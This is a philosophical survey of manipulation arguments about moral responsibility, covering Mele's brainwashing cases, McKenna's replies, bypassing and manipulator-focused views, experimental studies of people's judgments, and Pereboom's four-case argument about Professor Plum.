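The same reasoning applies to Sally, though Talbert discusses an earlier version of the story in which Beth receives Chuck's values. George's family would be right to resent the woman who killed him, because she decided that his life mattered less than her wish to kill him. Talbert can also set aside whether the killer is still Sally. Her identity would matter if someone wanted her to repay a loan from the week before, but people can resent the person in front of them for what she has just done, whoever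 she is.

That works on the afternoon of the killing, but less well the next morning, when the psychologists have restored Sally's old character and George's family faces a gentle woman who remembers everything. McKenna replies for the internalist that someone can be blameworthy even if there is no longer any point in blaming her. A wrongdoer who falls into a coma just as we begin to reproach her still deserves reproach. But the restored Sally is awake and could understand what was said to her. If she really was blameworthy, reproaching her would have as much point as reproaching any repentant killer, yet most people would probably think it cruel.

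Talbert admits that Strawson himself might not have agreed with him, since Strawson suggested suspending blame towards a person whose mind someone had "systematically perverted". The blame Talbert defends is also fairly modest, consisting of emotions and demands that are fitting responses to another person's contempt. McKenna discusses blame that a person deserves simply for what she did. A historicist might accept that Ann's resentment of Beth is fitting and still deny that Beth deserves to suffer for what she did.

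### Ten years later

Talbert's best argument against historicism is that the view makes it hard to explain how a manipulated person becomes responsible over time. Suppose ten years pass after Beth's brainwashing. It is hard to believe that nothing she does in those years deserves praise or blame. Mele describes the manipulated person as not responsible "for a time", and Talbert asks what could change in the meantime. Children become responsible as they acquire abilities that adults have, but Beth had those abilities on the first day. If she needs time to assess her new values, her assessment will rely on standards that the brainwashers gave her.

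A journal referee suggested that Beth's implanted values might become easier to shed as the years pass. Talbert answers that the brainwashing may still affect her decision whether to shed them. But a historicist can add that over ten years Beth will have bad weeks, failed projects and friends who complain, and none of these will come from the brainwashers. Experience can teach her things that her implanted standards didn't cover, so her responsibility could grow gradually without any single event creating it.

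Talbert also questions the contrast between Chuck and the victim of manipulation. Mele emphasises that Chuck turned himself into a wholehearted killer. But only someone who already found that life attractive would have set out to do this, and Chuck didn't choose to find it attractive. A historicist who excuses people for values they didn't choose has no obvious point at which to stop excusing people.

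This seems to threaten even Mele's modest condition, which excuses Sally partly because she was responsible for her earlier kindness. If nobody is responsible for their own character, nobody meets that condition. Mele could answer that people can be responsible for their character without being responsible for everything that shaped it. A teenager who works for years at becoming kinder earns some credit, even if she didn't choose her desire to be kind.

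### Converts and new parents

Cases in which psychologists give someone a murderer's values overnight are fictional, but people's values do sometimes change suddenly without their choosing it. De Marco and Cyr mention religious converts and new parents, some of whom report radical changes that they neither foresaw nor controlled. Philosophers including Arpaly and McKenna use such people to defend the responsibility of manipulated agents. A woman who has always put her career first might hold her newborn son and find by evening that she would give it up for him. We would still consider her devotion her own and give her credit for getting up at night to feed him.

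*Psychiatric Disorder and the Reactive Attitudes* adds the cases of people who emigrate, take up drugs or enter convents. It presents one possible view of how a radical change of character affects responsibility. On this view, we still hold the immigrant and the nun responsible because their new actions come from their new personalities.

As De Marco and Cyr report, McKenna thinks these cases are the closest a compatibilist can come to direct intuitive support for the claim that manipulated agents can be responsible. He says our intuitions developed alongside our ordinary practices, so we shouldn't expect them to settle cases extremely unlike ordinary life. On this approach, we should form our view of sudden changes by thinking about the new mother and only then consider Sally.

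Mele has replied to this use of converts, as have Haji and Cuypers. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* counts all three among the philosophers who think bypassing is what matters. This view lets them distinguish converts from Beth. A typical convert has listened to a preacher, argued with friends and had the chance to walk out, whereas the brainwashers gave Beth nothing she could have accepted or rejected.

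The distinction is less convincing for the new mother, who probably didn't assess anything before she loved her son. But Mele's 1995 condition exempts a value if the person already had attitudes that would support her identifying with it, and most new parents had such attitudes. The woman may have wanted a child, or thought that parents ought to love their children. Unlike Sally's old values, which ruled out wanting to kill, the mother's didn't rule out her new love, so she doesn't meet his 2019 condition either.

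The hardest cases for the historicist would be conversions that overturn all of a person's earlier values. In the Book of Acts, Saul is persecuting Christians when a light and a voice from heaven stop him on the road to Damascus, and he soon becomes a missionary, better known as Paul. Christians admire Paul's work without first deciding whether the vision engaged his judgment or overwhelmed it. Paul himself, however, credited his labours to the grace of God.

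These examples are good evidence that a value can be a person's own even if it came suddenly and she didn't choose it. They are weaker evidence about bypassing, because the clearest examples either involve some use of the person's judgment or build on something she already cared about.

### Suzie Instant

McKenna gives another case, in which there is no earlier character to bypass. A god creates Suzie Instant in a moment as a healthy thirty-year-old in a deterministic world, with false memories of a whole life. She can't shed some of her values, and she is proud of having worked for them, although she never did. She acts on one of these values when she could have done otherwise, in whatever sense of "could" a compatibilist accepts.

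The same god also makes Suzie Normal as a zygote and lets her develop for thirty years in the ordinary way. At thirty she is in exactly the same state of mind as Suzie Instant, faces the same choice and makes it the same way. McKenna thinks any compatibilist will find it hard to deny that Suzie Normal acts freely. If she does, it seems arbitrary to deny that Suzie Instant acts freely too, just because the causes of her action arrived all at once.

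McKenna then supposes that Suzie Normal's life happens to match Ann's. Mele intended a Beth who could not do otherwise, so McKenna stipulates that she can, like the others. At the moment of choice, Ann, Beth and both Suzies are then alike in every present respect. If Suzie Instant's present state is enough to make her responsible, Beth's must be enough to make Beth responsible too.

A defender of Mele's negative condition can reply that Suzie is responsible partly because of her present state and partly because she has no history of brainwashing, since she has no history at all. Haji and Cuypers treat the two women differently for another reason, which McKenna mentions. They accept a positive historical condition but apply it only to people who have a past.

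McKenna answers the defender of the negative condition by asking why brainwashing should matter. He imagines a second Ann, whose parents were obsessive professors and who absorbed their values without ever questioning them. If brainwashers replaced those values, they would not be destroying anything she had worked for. Yet the replacement seems to undermine her responsibility as much as Beth's brainwashing undermines Beth's. McKenna attributes this to her losing the opportunity to shape her own values. Suzie Instant never had that opportunity, so if it is what matters, Beth and Suzie are either both responsible or both not.

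Talbert grants that Beth lost the chance to assess her values but denies that responsibility depends on having had it. McKenna objects instead that many ordinary people may have had little chance to assess the values they live by. Even those who had the chance often knew too little to foresee what sort of person their choices would make them.

The argument from Suzie doesn't favour either side unless one is surer about Suzie than about Beth, and McKenna, who did most to work out the internalist's replies to Mele, wasn't. In 2012 he still called himself agnostic. He said that internalism, the view that history doesn't matter, was more elegant but seemed to him shallower, for reasons he couldn't fully explain. He later developed a historical theory of his own in *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2016). In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* he proposes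 a historical requirement for developed agents but none for beginners such as toddlers.

### Lost autonomy, or responsibility for fewer things

Even people who accept the arguments for Beth's responsibility may feel that something is wrong with her new life. According to Fischer, we notice that Beth no longer directs her own life and wrongly conclude that she can't deserve praise or blame for what she does.

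A person can be responsible for an action without being autonomous. For example, a man might run the family shop exactly as his father taught him, never ask why, and shortchange customers as his father did. He hardly governs himself, but his customers can blame him. Still, most participants in the experiments on cases like Sally's seemed to agree with Mele, and Fischer's explanation implies that many of them confused autonomy with responsibility.

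An internalist who adopts this explanation also concedes Mele's conclusion about Beth, since his 1995 argument was about autonomy. Frankfurt can't adopt the explanation if he thinks that origins make no difference to autonomy. It also doesn't fit easily with Fischer's own work, since the historical condition he defended with Ravizza already excuses Beth. If the explanation is right, philosophy is one of Beth's ends because she values it for its own sake, and she is responsible for what she does in pursuing it, but she didn't acquire that end by governing herself.

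McKenna attributes the unease to a difference in what Ann and Beth are responsible for. They are equally responsible for working through the weekend. Ann is also responsible for being someone who would, but Beth isn't responsible for having become that sort of person. As De Marco and Cyr put it, victims of mid-life manipulation are responsible for fewer things. McKenna's view differs from Cyr's proposal that manipulation makes a person less responsible for the act itself.

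McKenna, following Arpaly, adds that we can hold Beth responsible while acknowledging that the manipulators violated her autonomy and wronged her. This wrong may also be a reason to go easy on her. A child who lies may deserve blame, but if bullies drove him to it, concern may be a better response than reproach.

Mele rejects McKenna's suggestion that manipulated agents are responsible for fewer things than other agents but no less responsible for what they do. The suggestion seems more plausible for Beth, who did nothing terrible, than for Sally. If McKenna is right, Sally is just as blameworthy for killing George as Chuck is for killing Don, and the only difference is that Chuck is also to blame for his character. But people who excuse Sally usually mean to excuse her for the killing.

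McKenna's proposal implies that money is Hanna's own end, and that she can be fully to blame for what she does to get it. She would be to blame for cancelling the recital, but not for having become someone who cared more about selling a cello than about keeping a promise to a hospice.

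## Does it matter that another person did the implanting?

Philosophers who excuse Sally for killing George disagree about why. Some, including Mele, point to how she got her new values, through a process that bypassed her own judgment. Others hold that she isn't responsible because she was carrying out the psychologists' will. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr call the first kind of view a bypassing view and the second a manipulator-focused view. They think most of the newer explanations of our verdicts on manipulated agents are manipulator-focused.

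Sally's case can't show whether it matters that the psychologists bypassed her judgment or that they used her, since they did both. Natalie's case separates the two. After an electromagnetic storm, she wakes up with a killer's values, thinks the matter over much as Sally did, and kills her neighbour. The storm bypassed her judgment completely, but nobody was using her.

On a bypassing view, Natalie isn't responsible, for the same reason that Sally isn't. On a manipulator-focused view, she has no excuse, because nobody manipulated her. Defenders of manipulator-focused views often accept this result, and they have to treat any other accident the same way. If a brain tumour had given Hanna her love of money, a bypassing theorist could excuse her for letting the hospice down, but a manipulator-focused theorist could not. The size of the change still matters on a bypassing view. A storm that left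 Natalie with one extra craving for snacks wouldn't excuse her, just as the subliminal message doesn't excuse Carl.

These claims are all about responsibility. Sally, unlike Natalie, also has a complaint against somebody, because the psychologists wronged her. That may be enough to make their positions feel different, but it doesn't show that only one of them is to blame for a killing. Someone who thinks of autonomy as independence from other people's control could say that Sally lost it and Natalie didn't, even if they are equally responsible. The storm seems to have harmed Natalie as much as the psychologists harmed Sally.

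Natalie's case also helps answer the worry that we may be so ready to blame the psychologists that we let Sally off too easily. Mele's story of the goddess Diana and the zygote she designs raises the same worry, which Mele addressed by supposing that Diana is "stark raving mad" and so not responsible herself. As De Marco and Cyr explain, Natalie's story goes further by removing the manipulator altogether. Anyone who still excuses Natalie must have some other reason.

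The best argument for manipulator-focused views comes from Diana's zygote. Mele calls the man who grows from it Ernie, and compares him with Bernie, who is exactly like Ernie except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people judge that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie for the action Diana planned. A manipulator-focused theorist can explain this difference, but a bypassing theorist can't, because nothing bypassed Ernie's capacities.

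### Liu's machine

Most writers have counted storms and similar accidents against manipulator-focused views. Xiaofei Liu argued in 2022 that these cases support such views. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco 2022) sets out Liu's argument and replies to it.

In Liu's example, Professor Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals that a machine sends out at random. Nobody designed the machine or controls it. The signals act on his senses, give him his character, values and habits of reasoning, and prompt particular thoughts on particular occasions. By luck, he ends up thinking like anyone else and meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. Under the influence of the signals, he plans and carries out the murder of Mrs. White.

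Liu sees no relevant difference between this Plum and an ordinary person in a deterministic world, whose character also comes from impersonal causes. A compatibilist should therefore hold Plum responsible. If so, failing to excuse him doesn't count against manipulator-focused views.

Liu adds a dilemma for bypassing theorists, starting with the version in which no person controls the machine. If they excuse Plum because the signals bypassed his judgment, they must also excuse everyone in a deterministic world and give up compatibilism. If they hold him responsible, they must also hold him responsible when a person uses the machine to send the same signals, since he has no less control in that version. But he is then a manipulated agent of the sort they wanted to excuse.

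De Marco answers that the story is described in too little detail to support both halves of the dilemma at once. He distinguishes two ways of filling in the details, and first supposes that the signals affect Plum only once, shortly before the murder.

In the strong version, Plum's earlier values ruled out even a desire to kill Mrs. White, and the signals suddenly replace those values. This Plum is like Natalie, and a bypassing theorist can excuse him without excusing everyone. Determinism doesn't stop people from having or using the capacity to assess their values, so it doesn't imply that all their values bypassed that capacity. Even when an ordinary person acquires an attitude through bypassing, the change is rarely so large.

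In the weak version, the signals do no more than a friend's provoking remark might. They draw Plum's attention to something, and he decides for himself what to do about it. De Marco accepts that this Plum is responsible, and would be even if a person had sent the signals. He denies that this is hard to believe. He cites McKenna, who compares such signals to the way bad digestion, a spike in blood sugar or an unexpected remark about one's father can affect a decision. We don't usually excuse people because of such things.

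This seems right about a single dose of signals, but Liu's Plum receives them throughout his life. De Marco considers a lifetime of strong changes, which adds no new difficulty because the latest change excuses Plum for the murder. He also considers a lifetime of weak signals from the machine. Bypassing theorists and manipulator-focused theorists will probably both hold Plum responsible in that case, so it doesn't help us choose between their views.

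The difficult case is one in which a person nudges Plum slightly, thousands of times over his lifetime, until he decides to kill Mrs. White. Because no single nudge changed him radically, a bypassing theorist has to treat him like the man the machine nudged at random. De Marco isn't sure what people will think about this. He points out that Plum controlled every choice he made, and that advertisers and designers already use repeated small influences to steer us towards particular purchases and votes.

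The comparison with advertising is not very close. Advertisers compete with one another, and for most of history they couldn't adjust each message to what a particular person did after the last one, whereas Plum's manipulator can. If we are inclined to excuse Plum here but not when the machine did the nudging, another person's involvement does seem to matter, at least when that person keeps adjusting the manipulation.

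### What a manipulator adds

Gideon Yaffe argued in 2003 that indoctrination undermines freedom by leaving its victim fewer possible lives. He imagines a prisoner like Kaspar Hauser, the youth who turned up in Nuremberg in 1828 with a story of having grown up in a dark cell. Someone confines the prisoner from early childhood to make him docile and unlikely to rebel against a certain monarch. Yaffe compares him with a person who undergoes the same confinement and conditioning by misfortune. Nothing will stop the unlucky person if he starts to become more rebellious, but if the prisoner does, his captor will take steps to bring him back. The prisoner therefore has fewer lives open to him.

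Yaffe was mainly thinking about slow conditioning by fairly ordinary people, and his account is plausible there. It doesn't carry over easily to Sally. Her psychologists could die as soon as they finished the operation, and then, as De Marco and Cyr point out, they could no longer correct her course. Most people who excuse her would still excuse her.

The account also needs to say more about what the manipulator does. In a typical version of an example Frankfurt made famous in 1969, a neuroscientist secretly monitors a man's brain, ready to make him choose a certain way if he isn't going to do so on his own. The man chooses that way on his own, so the neuroscientist never intervenes. Fewer lives are open to this man too, but he seems responsible for his choice. A manipulator-focused theorist can answer that the manipulator must actually intervene.

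Robyn Repko Waller includes that requirement. On her account, a person deserves less praise or blame for an action than she otherwise would if three things are true:

1. Someone else effectively intends her to do it.
2. That person brings it about by intervening.
3. She did not intentionally bring it about that the other person has this intention.

This covers Ernie, and it covers Sally even if the psychologists are dead. But it also seems to cover a man whose friend suggests that he eat a chocolate bar because he has been irritable all morning. Waller could say that the suggestion reduces the man's responsibility only slightly. But then she needs to explain why Diana reduces Ernie's responsibility so much more, and nothing in the three conditions explains this.

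A more serious problem concerns actions that the manipulators never intended. De Marco and Cyr suppose that a second neighbour, Henry, sees Sally getting rid of George's body. She now has the values of someone who leaves no witnesses, so she kills him as well. The psychologists had planned only George's death. On Waller's account, they therefore reduce Sally's responsibility for killing George but not for killing Henry, though she kills both men because of the same implanted values. In another variation, the psychologists have the wrong address and alter Sally instead of a woman called Hallie. They intended nothing for Sally, so Waller's account does nothing to excuse her.

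It might help to say that the manipulator reduces responsibility for any action that roughly fits the plan. Killing Henry fits a plan to kill George fairly well. But suppose the psychologists wanted Sally to bake a pie for her neighbour, botched the operation and made her a murderer. The murder doesn't fit their plan at all, and it is hard to see why their good intentions should make Sally more to blame for it.

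A similar difficulty arises for Eric Christian Barnes's view that a fully free person must be able, in some nearby possible situation, to act on an idea that nobody in her community communicated to her. Barnes counts Diana as a member of Ernie's community because she directly shaped his development. De Marco and Cyr doubt that anyone can communicate an idea to a person by modifying a zygote. Even if Diana can, the psychologists communicated nothing to Sally about Henry.

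Marcela Herdova proposes that Ernie is Diana's tool. She lists typical features of being someone's tool and holds that enough of them together can reduce or remove responsibility. For example, the user covertly ensures that the person acts in certain ways, has an interest in those actions, and could have made him do something else. Most of the features on her list apply to Carl when he eats a snack because of a subliminal message. Fewer apply to Sally when the psychologists have the wrong address. So on Herdova's proposal, Carl seems to have a better excuse for eating a snack than Sally has for committing murder.

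Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias try to avoid relying on the manipulator's intentions. They identify an action's causal source as the earlier event that best predicts the action across changes in that event and in the surrounding circumstances. This is usually the person's own decision, but not in Ernie's case. Suppose that just after he decides to act, his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets what he was going to do. Ernie couldn't have allowed for the message when he decided, but Diana would have foreseen it and designed the zygote differently. Her decision therefore predicts his action better than his own does, so she is its source.

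This account makes a victim's responsibility depend on how skilled the manipulator was. De Marco and Cyr imagine the first operation of a novice neurosurgeon, who tries to turn a sweet woman called Nelida into a killer. He succeeds by pure luck. When he tries again on other people, most of them die, and the survivors end up with oddities such as an obsession with petting penguins. If he had wanted a slightly different result from Nelida's operation, he would probably have failed, so his decision is a poor predictor of what she does. Nelida plans carefully and shoots well, so her own decision is a good predictor. On Deery and Nahmias's account, she is therefore the source of the killing. Few people who excuse Sally would hold Nelida responsible because her surgeon was incompetent. (Waller's account handles this case better, because it doesn't require the manipulator to be skilled.)

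Two cases about a man called Mac raise a similar problem. Mac is driving a truck that carries a machine for rewriting people's values. The truck hits a rumble strip, and his coffee cup falls onto the machine's button. The signal strikes Claudia, asleep on a bus in the next lane, and she later kills her neighbour. The signal, the change in Claudia and the killing are the same in both cases. In the first, Claudia is a stranger to Mac, and the accident is so unlikely that her own decision is probably the source of the killing. In the second, Mac was on his way to alter Claudia and would have done it later if the cup hadn't fallen, so his decision is the better predictor of the killing, and she has an excuse.

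A defender could correctly reply that Claudia was in Mac's power in the second story, but Mac wasn't exercising that power when the cup fell. His power resembles that of the neuroscientist who monitors a man's brain but never acts.

Bypassing theorists can give the same verdict on all these women, because when each killed, she acted on values that someone or something had radically changed without engaging her judgment. They can also give that verdict on a version of Sally whose decision isn't determined, so that until the last moment she might kill either George or his son. If she kills the son, she does something that the psychologists, who want George dead, neither intended nor ensured, but she still acts on Chuck's values.

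De Marco and Cyr say that every existing view has some result that is hard to accept, which for bypassing views is Ernie's case, and they don't conclude that manipulator-focused views must fail. Their examples will also matter less to someone who already thinks Natalie is responsible, since that person can say that the bus passenger in Mac's first story is in the same position as Natalie. But Henry's murder is harder to dismiss, because that story has a manipulator who has done to Sally exactly what he set out to do.

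A philosopher might be able to accept both explanations, excusing Sally and Natalie because of the bypassing and Ernie because someone designed his life for a purpose. The drawback is that excuses for manipulated people would no longer have a single basis, and the philosopher would still have to explain what difference a designer makes in Ernie's case.

### Experiments on manipulated agents

Much of this argument rests on what "many people" would judge, and psychologists and philosophers have tested some of these judgments. Adam Feltz's 2013 study comes closest to testing Natalie. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, report that Feltz compared judgments about a person in whom someone implants desires, one with genetic programming, one with a certain cultural training, and one in a deterministic world. Participants'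 ratings of free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly across all four cases. A brain tumour also reduced ratings of responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did.

That is some evidence for the manipulator-focused side, since participants seem to have thought an accident was less of an excuse than manipulation. But it doesn't show that they would give an accident no weight as an excuse, which is what most manipulator-focused views require.

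Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw published a study in 2015 about workers who attack a village. Participants blamed the workers less when the government had intentionally manipulated them into attacking than when it had influenced them unintentionally or its plan had worked in a way it didn't intend. Deery and Nahmias cite this in support of their view. De Marco and Cyr reply that the difference was small, and that the workers didn't undergo the complete reversal that Sally did. Both points matter, because participants who care slightly about whether the government meant the attack to happen might care much less about whether Sally's psychologists meant Henry to die.

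Murray and Lombrozo investigated which features of manipulation reduce responsibility. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read one version of one of six short stories in which a chain of events ends in a death. In one story, a businessman having breakfast in Manhattan jumps up and knocks over a table, which kills a man called Cedric. In the version with full manipulation, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper wants Cedric dead and drops a pill into the businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone. In the version without manipulation, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

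Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the businessman was morally responsible, had exercised free will, deserved blame and had caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged these answers into one score. They then varied one feature of the tourist's role at a time. Three features had no significant effect on the businessman's score: whether a human or an animal set things off, whether the tourist acted on purpose, and whether he foresaw what the businessman would do. Other features did affect it. The table gives the average scores across all six stories for the person in the businessman's position when he meant to kill.

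| Feature of the manipulator's role | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full manipulation, compared with an animal or object | 5.74 | 3.52 |
| Intends to make the other person act | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Also brings it about by bypassing, for example with a drug | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Bypassing lowered the responsibility score far more than either intention did. It was the only one of the three features that took the score below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

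Murray and Lombrozo also found that participants tended to hold the tourist less responsible when the businessman meant to kill Cedric, though the businessman couldn't have influenced a tourist who had already acted. This weakens the case that the manipulator's intentions matter, because participants may just divide responsibility between two people who want the same death. The tourist's intentions affected the businessman's perceived responsibility significantly more than the reverse only in the two experiments that involved bypassing.

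These results support bypassing views, with some qualifications. In every story that involved bypassing, someone did it on purpose, so the experiments did not test a case like Natalie's. A version in which the pill fell by accident would have helped separate the two explanations. The drug also gave the businessman a desperate wish to kill, whereas Sally calmly reviewed her new desire and found that it fitted her values. De Marco and Cyr add that the tourist's pill and the pigeon's nut differ in two ways, because the pill also changes the businessman much more than the nut does.

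### The deep self

In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Chandra Sripada tested a further explanation, that readers may not picture manipulated agents as philosophers intend. Philosophers rarely say how a manipulator could guarantee that a child will grow up to kill a particular woman, so readers have to imagine it. They may imagine that he feeds the child lies about her and hides peaceful ways of settling quarrels, which Sripada calls corrupted information. Readers may also doubt that anyone can wipe a mind clean, and so picture the implanted values as a surface layer over the person's real ones. Sripada calls the conflict between the layers deep self discordance.

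Björnsson's *Outsourcing the deep self* describes Sripada's main study before criticising it. The study's 240 participants read about Bill, who hates Mrs. White, thinks clearly about whether to kill her, kills her and wholeheartedly endorses the killing. They also read that Dr. Z, an expert at indoctrination, planned to raise an orphan to kill Mrs. White and had already succeeded with five other children and other targets. Half the participants then learned that Dr. Z had raised Bill according to this plan. The other half learned that another family adopted Bill at the last minute and that he came to hate Mrs. White by chance.

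Participants rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with statements about Bill's free will, responsibility, information and deep self. Those who read that Dr. Z had raised him rated him as having significantly less free will and responsibility. In Sripada's statistical model, judgments about corrupted information and the deep self accounted for 82% of this effect, and the remainder was weak and not statistically significant. Sripada concluded that people see a manipulated person as less responsible because they think manipulation damages his psychology, not because they think the causes lay outside his control.

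Part of that 82% may come from the wording. Two of the three statements about Bill's deep self mention Dr. Z, and one of them says that Dr. Z constrained Bill to act against what he wanted deep down. Participants who had just read that Dr. Z never carried out his plan could reject that statement whatever they thought about Bill's deep self. Participants also held Bill less responsible when he had been manipulated, but on average those who read that Dr. Z had raised him still leaned towards agreeing that he was morally responsible for the killing.

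Björnsson ran a new study to address several weaknesses he saw in Sripada's and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that most of the effect of manipulation doesn't come from worries about the deep self. Instead, people think that factors outside Bill's control ultimately explain the killing, and this makes them doubt his free will. These two judgments largely explain why they also say that the killing doesn't reflect who he is deep down. Björnsson infers that the ordinary idea of a deep self, unlike the philosophers' one, depends partly on where a person's motives came from.

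Neither explanation gives another person's will a special role. If readers imagine the old Sally surviving beneath the new values, they can also imagine the old Natalie surviving. If they excuse Sally because outside factors explain what she did, the same reason applies to Natalie, since a storm is an outside factor too. So both explanations predict that people will treat the two women alike, but Feltz's result about the tumour suggests that people may treat them somewhat differently.

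Sripada's explanation also works better for Sally than for Bill in one respect. Bill was an infant when Dr. Z took him, so readers have to guess at what his real values might have been. Sally was known for her kindness. Mele says the psychologists erased it, but a reader who doubts that this is possible will think Sally is acting against her real self. That reader excuses her for the same reason Frankfurt excuses the unwilling addict, so the excuse doesn't show that history matters.

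Corrupted information is less relevant, since Sally keeps her memory and knows perfectly well what killing George involves.

### Are good values more one's own?

Readers may also favour Sally's old values because they approve of them. As Björnsson reports, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe presented evidence in 2013 that people associate someone's deep self more with feelings and beliefs that they themselves approve of. In a 2014 paper, Newman, Julian De Freitas and Knobe argued that people's moral views influence how they assign praise and blame, happiness or weakness of will by changing what they believe about the person's true self.

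Readers may reach their verdict on Sally because they admire kindness and abhor murder, so they take the kind woman to be the real one and see the killing as something that happened to her. This explanation doesn't appeal to bypassing or manipulators, and it would also account for the verdict on Natalie.

However, this can't be the whole explanation, because the same readers blame Chuck. If they thought that bad values generally belong less to a person's real self, they should excuse him too, at least a little, but they don't, presumably because he made himself what he is. Mele's reversed story, in which the psychologists give Chuck kind values, also counts against it. If approval decided the matter, readers should say that the kindness is Chuck's own, or even that his better self has come out, and credit him for his charitable deeds. Many people judge that he deserves no credit. Björnsson's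 idea that a value's source affects whether people count it as part of the deep self fits both of Mele's stories better.

Approval of a value may have more influence when nobody has died and the question is whether the value is really the person's, not whether she is to blame. Readers of Hanna's story will probably think music is nobler than money, and this may be part of why they feel the cellist was the real Hanna. If so, they should react differently to a banker who cares only about money until neuroscientists secretly replace his greed with a devotion to the cello. Some will say he has become his real self, although the neuroscientists bypassed his judgment as completely as Hanna's.

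## If implanted values are not one's own, are anyone's?

Brainwashers gave Beth her devotion to work, and psychologists gave Sally her murderous values. Other people get their values from genes, parents, teachers and luck, and if determinism is true, they had no more control over those sources than Beth and Sally had over theirs. So a philosopher who excuses Hanna for letting the hospice down has to either explain why the same excuse doesn't cover everyone or accept, as Pereboom does, that it does.

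Pereboom's conclusion concerns responsibility in the "basic desert" sense, as Caruso explains in *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. In this sense, a person is responsible for a wrong action if she deserves blame just because she did it and understood that it was wrong. The blame needs no further justification, such as deterring others. Most of the philosophers who have replied to Pereboom are discussing the same kind of responsibility.

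### Four versions of Professor Plum

Pereboom tells four stories in which Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. In each, Plum passes the tests that leading compatibilists have proposed. He doesn't act from an irresistible desire. The killing is in character, since he often reasons selfishly, though not always. His second-order desires agree with the desire he acts on, as Frankfurt requires. His reasoning also responds to reasons, so he would have spared White in some situations where his reasons were different, and he can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. Only the causes of his selfish reasoning differ:

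1. Neural intervention: neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states by a technology like radio. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. Without this he would not have killed her.
2. Programming: neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that he would kill White in the circumstances he now faces.
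3. Strict upbringing: Plum's community trained him to reason in the same selfish way. The training ended before he was able to prevent or change it.
4. Ordinary determinism: Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, including the murder.

Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum doesn't deserve blame when the neuroscientists press the button. He then asks why the programmed Plum should be any more responsible. The neuroscientists intervened decades before the murder instead of seconds before it, but Pereboom thinks it would be unprincipled to make responsibility depend on the length of the delay. If the programmed Plum is not responsible, Pereboom finds nothing in the strict upbringing that would make the trained Plum responsible either.

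Under ordinary determinism, nobody has shaped Plum for a purpose, and a compatibilist may object that this difference is what matters. Pereboom answers with a further case, in which a machine that came into existence by chance produces the same states in Plum that the neuroscientists did. He thinks this Plum is not responsible either, so the involvement of other people can't be what excuses the others. Pereboom concludes that the first three Plums are not responsible, and that the best explanation is that factors beyond their control determined their decisions, which is equally true of the ordinary Plum. Liu later used a machine of this kind to defend the opposite conclusion.

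Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, claims that Pereboom doesn't need the last inference. If readers excuse the Plum whom the machine controls, they have already accepted that manipulators are not essential to the excuse, so nothing stops them from excusing the ordinary Plum. The argument then depends heavily on the machine case. Participants in Feltz's study treated a brain tumour as a weaker excuse than an intentional manipulator, so some readers will probably be less sure that the machine excuses Plum than that the neuroscientists do.

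A compatibilist could also suspect that several small differences add up. If responsibility comes in degrees, as Cyr argued in his series of cases about Carl, each Plum might be a little more responsible than the one before. De Marco and Cyr note that Amaya has used theories of vagueness to clarify this dispute. But the compatibilist would have to say which feature increases from case to case. It can't be Plum's chance to live with his values and test them against experience, because the programmed Plum had as much of it as the ordinary Plum.

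### Is the first Plum acting at all?

McKenna's names for the two main replies to arguments like this are now standard. The hard-line reply is that the manipulated person is not excused. The soft-line reply is that the manipulated person is excused but differs in a relevant way from ordinary people in a deterministic world.

The most influential soft-line reply to Pereboom concerns his first case, which he later rewrote because of it. In the original, published in his 2001 book *Living without Free Will*, there was no single press of a button. Neuroscientists had created Plum, and they manipulated him by "directly producing his every state from moment to moment". Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, points out that this fits badly with the rest of the story, in which Plum regulates his own behaviour. She argues that Pereboom faces a dilemma:

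- If Plum's own states control what he does, the neuroscientists are harmless, and a compatibilist can hold him responsible.
- If the neuroscientists control what he does, Plum doesn't regulate himself, and a compatibilist can excuse him without excusing anyone else.

Demetriou thinks the manipulation that excuses Plum does so by destroying his agency. In an ordinary person, even if determinism is true, each mental state helps to cause the next. When the neuroscientists produce every one of Plum's states directly, his thoughts follow one another without causing one another, like the frames of a film.

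Matheson replies that the neuroscientists don't have to cut the links between Plum's thoughts. Once they have produced one state, it can help produce the next, and they need only add whatever is missing. He compares them to a friend who keeps badgering someone to do what that person has already agreed to do but wouldn't do otherwise. To know when to intervene, the neuroscientists must monitor Plum's brain, so his own thoughts affect what they do. Matheson adds that ordinary reasoning depends on outside causes too. For example, a hungry man decides to eat cake partly because he has found one in the fridge.

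This seems to make Plum an agent again, but it also makes him more like people we blame. If a friend badgers a man into carrying out a burglary he had already agreed to, we still blame the burglar. Matheson needs a case in which the neuroscientists control Plum much more completely than the friend controls the burglar, but Plum's own thinking still contributes to the result.

Pereboom instead changed the case, and the version with the button appeared in his 2014 book. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he compares the button to everyday influences. People tend to behave badly after disappointing news, and a disgusting smell can make them judge others more harshly, but nobody thinks such influences stop them from being agents.

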